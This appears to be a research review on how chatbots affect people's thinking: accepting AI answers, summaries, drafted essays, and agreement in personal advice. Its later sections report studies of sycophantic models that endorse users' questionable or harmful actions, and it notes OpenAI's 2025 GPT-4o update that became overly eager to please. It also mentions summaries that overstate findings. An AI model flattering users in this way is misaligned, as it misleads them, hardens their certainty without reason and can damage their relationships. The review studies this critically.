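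A bigger problem is that 26 of the 40 claims were false, so a person who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, well above the average before advice. Any style that made people more suspicious could therefore raise their scores without improving their judgement. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that each style always appeared with the same five claims, so some styles may have had easier claims.

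Some of the "unreliable" advice was also quite informative. For a claim about noble gases, the Triggering Distrust version described them as generous gases of high social standing but still mentioned that they were odourless and reacted little, so a reader who ignored the jokes could use the advice. The feedback after every claim would have helped people learn which adviser to doubt, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

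The study therefore gives little reason to make chatbots misleading, and Sabouri and colleagues advise against doing so without users' knowledge and consent. It gives somewhat better support for showing the steps between evidence and conclusion. Even the direct style differed from a typical chatbot reply, because it gave participants evidence and left the verdict to them. Participants grew more confident with every style, including those that didn't improve their accuracy.

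### When accepting the answer is reasonable

Most people get most of what they know from sources they haven't checked. Taking a pharmacist's word about a dose, for example, is not a worrying failure to think. If a chatbot is usually right, and right more often than the user's own quick search, accepting its answer is a sensible use of time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for research on over-reliance, because a decline in independent judgement may just be an efficient division of labour. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

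Their own figures support the reply better than the headline result suggests. In the first study, people scored 46% alone, 71% with a correct assistant and 32% with a wrong one. With an assistant that was right half the time, they would average about 51%. To match their unaided score, they would need one that was right about 36% of the time. For the group with bonuses and feedback, who did better unaided, that threshold is about 53%.

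Chatbots normally do far better than either figure on such puzzles, so the researchers had to plant the errors. But how reliable a chatbot must be to be worth following depends on the task. The planted errors did limited damage because so many people would have made them anyway. When users know a subject well, a wrong answer is more likely to replace a right one, so the chatbot needs to be more reliable.

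Comparisons of chatbot answers with search results also partly support the reply. In *Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches for Common Questions*, raters scored 51 chatbot answers and 51 search results about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The chatbots scored higher on objectivity and reproducibility, and there was no significant difference on safety, consensus, relevance or explainability. *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions* found that chatbots answered some questions about food poisoning better than Google Search did, such as how it differs from a stomach bug. These ratings assess only the text, though, and a person who compares several web pages may end up better informed than if they had read any one of them.

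Summaries can also introduce errors. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the researcher Peters describes summaries that overgeneralised when the original articles had not. The models tested included ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, which are now old, and current models may do this less. But a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it has turned a finding about one group of patients into a claim about everybody.

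It is uncertain whether search summaries save people time. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment on how the summaries affect people's searches. They explain in ProMarket that the summaries reduced clicks to outside websites, mainly when they appeared at the top of the page. Yet people with the summaries did not report finding information more easily or getting better results. They may have saved a few seconds per search without noticing, or used the summary in place of a page that would have served them equally well.

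Accurate summaries would also answer only part of the criticism, because Melumad and Yun found a difference even when the facts were identical. That difference matters more for some questions than others. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad does not object to using a chatbot for a quick factual question. The office manager can reasonably rely on a summary for the date of a public holiday, but would need more than a summary's conclusion to explain to the director why one firm gave up the four-day week.

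A summary with links can save time and still let people check the sources. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a similar approach, in which students use AI to clarify a question or draft a first answer, then use a search engine to verify and revise it. Both approaches depend on people doing the checking. Melumad and Yun gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four clicked on any. The participants still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who had searched the web.

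## Ready-made drafts in essays, coursework and office work

When a chatbot writes a draft, it selects the facts, as it does in a summary, and also what the writer will say about them. Writing is one of the main uses of chatbots, accounting for 40% of work-related messages in an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations cited in *Coach not crutch*. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the chatbot to change existing text, so many of them had presumably done some thinking beforehand. The concern about ready-made drafts applies most clearly to the other third.

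### Drafting as a way of thinking

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) starts from Flower and Hayes's classic model of composition, which divides writing into four activities: coming up with ideas, turning them into language, getting the words onto the page and judging the result. In this model, writers begin by searching their memory for what they know about the topic and the intended readers.

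These activities can affect each other. Suppose the office manager writes, "Sick leave will fall because staff will have an extra day to rest." On reading this, the manager wonders whether tiredness is why people are off, checks the records and finds that most absences are by parents looking after sick children. The manager has to change the sentence and may also have to change the recommendation. The manager's belief had been vague, and only trying to state it revealed the problem.

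Some drafting, however, requires little new thinking. A manager who settled the recommendation in a meeting loses little by leaving the wording to a chatbot, and people learn little from writing a routine reminder about parking.

### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people in the US and UK to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. The editor looked like a Reddit discussion page and had a GPT-3 autocomplete assistant. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against social media. Immediately after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking at each point.

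The researchers found a pattern they call "reactive writing," in which writers judge and extend the model's ideas before they have finished forming their own. It begins when a suggestion interrupts the writer's train of thought. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether to keep the suggestion, mostly based on whether they agree with it. Some participants kept sentences that merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

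Finally, the writer adapts the text. One participant accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people, then added personal experience to explain how it does so. The same person deleted "overall" from a sentence calling social media good for society, because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. That edit took thought, but the participant was revising a claim the model had supplied.

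Writers who check a draft by asking whether they agree with it will catch sentences they think are false, but not points that are missing. The office manager could agree with every line of a memo about morale and recruitment without noticing that it leaves out who will answer the phones on Fridays. Participants in the study felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, but their choices were limited to the ideas the assistant showed them.

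One participant, a trained writer, resisted the suggestions by typing fast enough to stop them from appearing. Another wrote counterarguments to them, so the assistant still influenced the topic, but the writer was hardly passive. A third said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, which seems more like a benefit than a loss.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. In 462 of those sessions people wrote without AI, and in the rest they had an assistant whose suggestions were either positive or critical about social media. On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. They appear to have spent much of the time they saved on writing in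 reading suggestions, so the assistant changed the kind of effort they made more than it reduced the total.

The assistant's suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

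Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone who had started writing about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about it. The difference between the two AI groups is better evidence, because the experimenters assigned the assistants. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and staying in touch with friends, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation.

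Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. That could be because the researchers told each assistant to argue one side, and a more neutral assistant might not have the same effect.

Unlike autocomplete, a chatbot writes only when asked, so it doesn't interrupt a half-formed sentence. But a manager who starts by asking for the whole memo loses the chance to form a sentence first, and the draft supplies every topic at once. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may exaggerate the effects of less intrusive tools, including chatbots used for planning.

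They propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or the writer's position would appear less often and in a sidebar, with several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. Similar reasoning underlies a design discussed later, in which the chatbot drafts only after the writer has begun.

### Offers to write more

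After drafting a manager's memo, a chatbot might offer to soften the tone for the director, add a paragraph on costs or turn the text into slides. These offers can keep the manager reacting to the chatbot after the first draft. The manager has to decide whether to accept them, when it might be more useful to consider what the memo still lacks or whether it is already long enough.

A chatbot's offer to soften a memo's tone leaves the argument mostly alone, while an offer to add a paragraph on costs proposes a new topic. A manager who accepts the second offer gets the paragraph without having decided what the main costs are. The offer could also remind the manager of something important, as the suggestions about misinformation did for one of Bhat's participants. The effect on the manager's thinking probably depends a lot on who then writes the paragraph. The chatbot could give the same reminder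 by pointing out that the memo doesn't mention costs and leaving the manager to write about them.

Bhat and colleagues didn't study closing offers, which people may find easier to ignore than text that appears at the cursor. Their results are a reason to suspect that such offers influence what people write about, but they don't show how much.

### The MIT essay study

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-publicised study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. Each person wrote under the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

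While participants wrote, the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They measured connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked. After each session, they interviewed participants and asked them to quote from the essay they had just written.

Kosmyna and colleagues report that brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up with repeated use.

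Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on*, a critique of the paper, that the study was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group. A small sample can still show a very large difference, but it makes the many finer comparisons unreliable.

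Stanković and colleagues' objections to the EEG analysis are more damaging. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose them. Even if the groups did not differ at all, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results. Kosmyna's team mentions a correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the team had applied it consistently.

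The paper also counts a connection as significant when it is stronger in one group than in another, so the count shows where two groups differ but not how strong connectivity was in either group overall. Even by this method, the results are mixed. According to Stanković and colleagues, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the no-tools group in the beta range, and stronger connectivity than the search group in some ranges.

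Even a flawless analysis would leave the meaning of the result unclear. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Reading and pasting text is a different task from composing it, so some difference in brain activity is unsurprising and isn't evidence of damage.

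The fourth session provides little support for cognitive debt. Only a third of the participants returned, and they wrote on topics they had already covered. No group kept its original tool while returning to a familiar topic, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching from the effect of familiarity. People who had written three essays without tools had also had more practice writing unaided than the former ChatGPT users. The paper also contradicts itself on recall in this session. Its results section reports that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, while its discussion reports the reverse.

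The simplest findings, which hold up best, are that people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at quoting their essays minutes later and felt less ownership of them. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, which counts against the idea that every outside tool reduces engagement. This result fits the view that engagement depends on whether people compose the sentences themselves.

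These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because people naturally remember fewer sentences and claim less ownership when they wrote less of the text. Stanković and colleagues point out that quoting one sentence is a poor test of understanding, and that the sentences in the ChatGPT essays may have been more complex and so harder to remember. The original researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better measure, but did not report the results.

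On the study's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate stages such as coming up with ideas and writing. Participants could have let ChatGPT choose their position, or chosen it themselves and had ChatGPT write it up. Either would make the essay harder to quote, but only the first hands over the decision about what to argue. Participants also complained that they had too little time, which may have made them use the chatbot more heavily than they would at home.

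### What students and office workers report

Surveys cover more ordinary use, but it is harder to infer causes from them. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. According to a summary by Choudhuri and colleagues, workers with more confidence in the technology did less critical thinking during tasks, and their role shifted from reasoning towards evaluating the AI's output.

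This resembles reactive writing, but the survey relied on workers' reports of their own thinking. Confidence in AI may have made them think less, or they may have felt most confident using it for routine tasks that needed little thought. Moving from producing work to checking it also isn't necessarily a loss, because a careful check can take a lot of thought. The survey would be more worrying if it had found that confident workers missed more errors.

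The survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues has similar limits. Heavier users reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. The links with routine use were −0.66, −0.41 and −0.21 respectively, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. Students who enjoyed technology, took risks with it and felt confident using computers were more prone to this pattern, and prior experience with generative AI didn't protect them.

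The researchers treat reflection, critical thinking and need for understanding as three parts of cognitive engagement, but their figures cast some doubt on this. They measured how far the scales overlapped, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (indistinguishable). Reflection overlapped far more with trust in AI (0.84) than with need for understanding (0.32), and critical thinking barely overlapped with need for understanding (0.07). If the three scales measured one general habit of engagement, they should have been more closely related. The survey shows that heavy users answered these questions differently, but it is weaker evidence that they had lost a single underlying habit.

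Choudhuri and colleagues also describe studies that measured learning more directly. Barcaui found that undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on assessments several weeks later. Kreijkes and colleagues reported that secondary-school students who relied on AI-written notes found comprehension tasks easier but retained less than students who made their own. These measures are closer to teachers' concerns than students' own estimates of how much they reflect.

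### Cover letters and learning from examples

*Coach not crutch*, by Lira and colleagues, provides the best evidence against the idea that ready-made text harms writing. In three large experiments, people practised rewriting cover letters and then rewrote a new one without AI. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

Participants first edited a badly written letter, which gave the researchers a baseline. They then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy for the reader to respond. In the first experiment, one group practised with a tool that instantly rewrote a letter according to those principles, a second practised alone, and a third did not practise. In the final test, participants had seven minutes and a financial incentive to do well, and they could not copy and paste.

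People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, although they had spent slightly less time practising and made only about a quarter as many keystrokes. The advantage was 0.38 standard deviations, which by a rough calculation puts the average person in the AI group ahead of about 65% of those who practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later.

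The second experiment compared AI with stronger alternatives. Forty-nine professional editors, with an average of 25 years' experience, gave one group personal feedback and rewritten versions of their letters. Another group used Google to find tips and examples. In the third experiment, some people only looked at an AI-written letter and did not practice.

| Experiment | AI practice compared with | Advantage in the unaided test (standard deviations) | Advantage a day later |
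|---|---|---|---|
| First (2,238 people) | Practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First | No practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Second (2,997 people) | Editors' feedback | 0.20 | – |
| Second | Google Search | 0.46 | – |
| Third (2,003 people) | Practising alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Third | Only seeing an AI-written letter | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who only looked at an example improved as much as people who had used the AI tool, even though they typed nothing and spent over two minutes less on the practice stage. The benefit seems to have come from seeing the principles applied to a real letter. Yet when the researchers described the first experiment to 150 other people, about 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

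Practising with AI didn't make participants overconfident either. They rated their own skill about the same as people who had practised alone, despite having learned more. This counts against the fear that a polished draft leads people to mistake the chatbot's ability for their own, at least after a single session.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool was built to apply, so the scores partly measure how well people copied the tool's style. A second AI model gave similar results, but it used the same principles. The researchers also asked people which of two letters would make them more likely to offer an interview. In the first experiment, they favoured letters from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone, a real but modest difference. In the second experiment, the AI group did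 no better on this measure than the group with human editors.

Practising alone was also a weak alternative, since people who did so performed no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all. They had spent only a few minutes rewriting, without a good example, so the AI group missed little by not practising that way. The comparison with professional editors is harder to dismiss, because those participants got expert help as well as a rewritten letter.

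### Why the results differ

Participants in the cover-letter experiments were given the content and asked to express it better, so they didn't have to decide what they believed, find evidence or choose between two positions. Compared with someone writing the four-day-week memo, they practised the wording but skipped most of the earlier steps. Bhat and colleagues studied people who were still working out what to say, so a suggestion could change their topic as well as their prose.

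The studies also measured different outcomes. The MIT researchers tested memory for particular sentences, while Lira and colleagues tested whether people could write a new letter. The results are compatible, because a person could be unable to quote an essay written with ChatGPT but still have learned from it how to organise a paragraph. If the office manager will never write another memo, learning the style doesn't matter much, but the manager still needs to be able to explain this one to the director.

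An example's usefulness also depends on what it shows. A good cover letter shows the features a learner needs to copy, such as short sentences and a clear order. Lira and colleagues point out that the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show the method used to reach it, and they don't know whether their findings would apply to such problems. A finished recommendation about working hours may be closer to the mathematics answer, because it shows how to present a decision but not which evidence the writer looked at and rejected.

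The participants were also well prepared to learn from the AI's text because they had just studied the five principles and knew what to look for. In the first experiment, 93% said they were at least somewhat motivated to improve their writing. A student with an essay due at midnight may paste the draft without studying it. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could reduce the benefit, and they tested only one session of AI use. Barcaui's students had to retain course material for weeks, which is harder than remembering how to improve a letter the next day.

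Neither kind of study fully answers the question about the memo. In a closer test, people would write recommendations either with a ready-made draft or from a blank page, then answer questions about their reasons and the evidence they had left out. A week later, everyone would write about a new problem without AI. Readers who didn't know which group each person had been in would judge the argument separately from the prose, because a ready-made draft might improve one and weaken the other.

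## Agreement and validation in personal advice

People also ask chatbots for advice about their own behaviour. Suppose an office manager puts one colleague down for every Friday shift without asking, and the colleague gets angry. The manager describes the dispute to a chatbot, which has only the manager's account to go on. A friend from the office might know that the colleague collects a child from school on Fridays. If the chatbot calls the rota reasonable, the manager may see no reason to ask why the colleague was angry.

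### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply for comparison. Nearly all the human replies were popular Reddit comments, and a few came from professional advice columnists.
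- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the readers had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about doubtful or harmful actions, such as a plan to lie about when some documents were sent.

In one of the forum posts, the author had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the author and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

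For the advice requests and the harmful statements, GPT-4o classified each reply as endorsing the action, rejecting it or doing neither. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements after excluding replies that did neither. On the advice requests, the models averaged about 87%, compared with 39% for the human replies. On the harmful statements, the models averaged 47%. For the forum posts, the models had to give a verdict without an explanation, and they found the author not at fault 51% of the time.

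The article's summary gives the overall gap as "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely", but the gap is in percentage points. In the first collection, people endorsed users 39% of the time and the models did so 87% of the time. That is a difference of 48 points, but it means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. For the second and third, the researchers used a baseline of zero, so a ratio between the models' rate and the human rate can't be calculated.

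The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the replies, because most took no clear side. A rough calculation from the full counts in the article's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, for the advice requests, the models openly endorsed the user in 25% of all replies, compared with 12% for humans, and openly rejected the user's action in 3%, compared with 19%. The models therefore differed from people at least as much in rarely objecting as in often approving. But the human replies used for comparison were blunt. One person told an advice-seeker, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded," wording that few friends would use even if they agreed.

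The result for the forum posts is hard to interpret. The models chose between two verdicts, and readers had voted every author in the wrong, so a model that guessed at random would also have sided with the author about half the time. To separate leniency from poor judgement, we would need to know how often the same models blamed authors whom the readers had cleared. When the models wrote full replies instead of bare verdicts, though, they still endorsed the author in 56% of cases.

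### Reading a verdict and discussing a real conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants read one of four disputes and imagined being the person who had described it. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants then read a reply that said the person was either in the wrong or not in the wrong. The second experiment used the same design with 801 people but labelled the replies as coming from either a person or an AI.

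The third experiment is closer to real use. The researchers looked for people who had been through a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off a party list, and screened out about half of those who applied. The remaining 800 discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both sets of instructions required a polite and empathic tone.

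Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change certain aspects of themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the agreeing reply than with the disagreeing one.

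| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Reading a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about one's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed something that had happened to them. They had presumably already formed a view of their own quarrel, whereas someone who has just read about a stranger's situation at Christmas has little prior opinion to weigh against the chatbot's reply. One point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one short conversation.

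Neither a friendlier tone nor labelling a reply as AI-written changed either rating. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Telling users that advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

In the reading experiments, participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read the disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but participants were told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, just after reading that they were one or the other.

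The lower willingness to repair may also not have been a mistake. In the reading experiments, Reddit's readers had at least judged the person to be at fault. For the live chat, the researchers looked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and had no independent account of what had happened. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology, and a few may have been persuaded to apologize anyway.

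### The missing person in the conversation

In an exploratory analysis of the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing version of the chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the disagreeing version. It brought up how that person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disagreeing version did so much more often.

This could explain why people became less willing to make amends. It is also the finding most relevant to reflection, because examining one's own position in a quarrel largely means imagining the other person's side. Like a ready-made draft, an agreeing reply could be entirely true and still leave out the other person's circumstances, such as the colleague's school run.

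However, the difference follows fairly directly from the instructions, because a chatbot can hardly explain why someone was wrong to exclude a sibling without mentioning the sibling. The analysis doesn't show that leaving out the other person caused the change in people's ratings. To find out, researchers could test a chatbot that takes the user's side but also describes how the other person might feel.

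*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea in a supplementary study of 1,099 people and found no support for it. Participants had one conversation about a conflict, either with a chatbot that agreed with them or with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

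### Does agreement raise certainty, or does disagreement lower it?

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong. In the live chat, the two groups rated their certainty of being right at roughly 5.2 and 4.2 out of 7, by a rough calculation. Without ratings from people who talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of this gap came from agreement raising certainty and how much came from criticism lowering it. Criticism could realistically account for the whole gap, since most people come away from a quarrel believing they were mostly right.

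The version in Science does not settle this. It adds the experiment with labels, but that experiment uses the same two kinds of reply, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a good reason to distrust a neutral chatbot as a comparison, but a group that had no conversation at all would not have this problem.

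Other researchers have used better comparisons, but none repeated the live chat with the missing group added. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal problems over three weeks with an agreeing, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or with none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. This suggests that much of the difference came from being challenged. Comparison with the group without a chatbot can't confirm this, because its members only filled in surveys at the start and end and had no conversations to rate.

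*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on political conversations with chatbots. Each had between 1,019 and 1,183 participants. In the first, people discussed gun control with an agreeing, a challenging or an unmodified chatbot, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Across the three experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts caused most of the hardening in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

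So agreement probably raises certainty, and the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured is probably the sum of two effects. One point is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much an agreeing chatbot raises the certainty of someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

Most people use chatbots that have no special instructions to agree or disagree, and the evidence about these chatbots conflicts. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues fed the live conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeing chatbot's than to the disagreeing one's. But this similarity doesn't show how ordinary or agreeing chatbots affect people compared with using no chatbot.

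*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also includes an unmodified chatbot. Its 557 participants had to discover a hidden rule, in a version of a classic task in which people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit, but their own experiment suggests the opposite.

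### An experiment with a group that talked to nobody

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, with a small chance of being lost. Other decisions involved investing money, estimating a tax bill or rating a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

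People who leaned towards sending a lot and people who leaned towards sending little ended up closer together after chatting than they would have without it, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across all the decisions. If agreement hardened people's views, the two groups should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the groups to end up further apart.

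The ordinary assistant was still sycophantic. It leaned towards flattery on all 30 decisions, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the option the participant favoured. The other 38% didn't, and some of these were evidently new to participants. The assistant with extra instructions to agree brought the two sides together less than the ordinary one did, though it didn't push them further apart than having no chat.

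Compared with no chat, talking to the ordinary assistant made people more confident that they had chosen well, even as their views moderated. On questions with a correct answer, it also made them more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some of the extra confidence was therefore justified, so not every increase in certainty should be treated as harm.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that people reflected more. People who chatted for longer did not moderate their views more, and neither did those whose assistant asked more questions. Views moved further when the assistant stated more facts and opposing arguments. People seem to have made better decisions because they had better information.

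These results may not apply to quarrels. An assistant can improve a tax estimate because it has knowledge that the user lacks. In a dispute between two people, the user often most needs the other person's account, which the assistant also lacks. It can only suggest what that account might be, and the agreeing chatbot in the live chats rarely did. Deciding how much of $3 to give away also does little to threaten a person's self-respect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other decisions, but nobody in their experiment had to consider whether they had hurt a friend.

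### Why agreement gets good ratings

People in the live chat rated the agreeing chatbot's quality about half a point higher out of 7. They also trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. These differences are surprisingly small, given that the other chatbot condemned their behaviour for eight rounds.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

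*Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and correcting them. This general preference doesn't contradict the other result, because a person can sincerely want a chatbot that challenges its users and still prefer one that takes their side after a quarrel.

A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings will teach it to give the replies people like in the moment. OpenAI described a clear example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users noticed that ChatGPT had become much too eager to please. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It concluded that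 user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The company's checks before release had the same weakness. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats, so the buttons may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

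The update worsened an existing tendency. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dates from November 2024, five months before the update, and it already endorsed users in 91% of the advice replies in which it took a side.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that regulators should require tests for it before release. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried about market incentives, because their participants found the extra-agreeable assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible, because people seem to like a chatbot that mostly agrees with them and dislike one that overdoes it. User ratings might therefore stop sycophancy from getting worse without reducing it.

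Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The messages were about economic decisions, though, and a model that gives balanced advice about investments could still flatter someone about a break-up. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which relationship advice drew the most sycophancy.

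The models that Cheng and colleagues tested on personal advice, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the results are more useful for showing how much models can differ than how current models behave. On the statements about harmful actions, endorsement rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's, so a high rate was evidently avoidable even in 2025.

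A preference for agreement could also affect whom people go to for advice. After three weeks, participants in the longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the agreeing chatbot as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Friends and relatives are the people most likely to know the other side of the story, so it would matter if people went to chatbots more and to them less.

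### When validation is appropriate

Sometimes the user has done the right thing. A person who asks whether it was selfish to leave a violent partner should be told clearly that it wasn't, and a chatbot that looked for the partner's point of view would do harm. Cheng and colleagues accept that endorsement isn't always harmful in answers to ordinary requests for advice. They measure how often a model endorses an action, so their results can't show how often the endorsement was justified.

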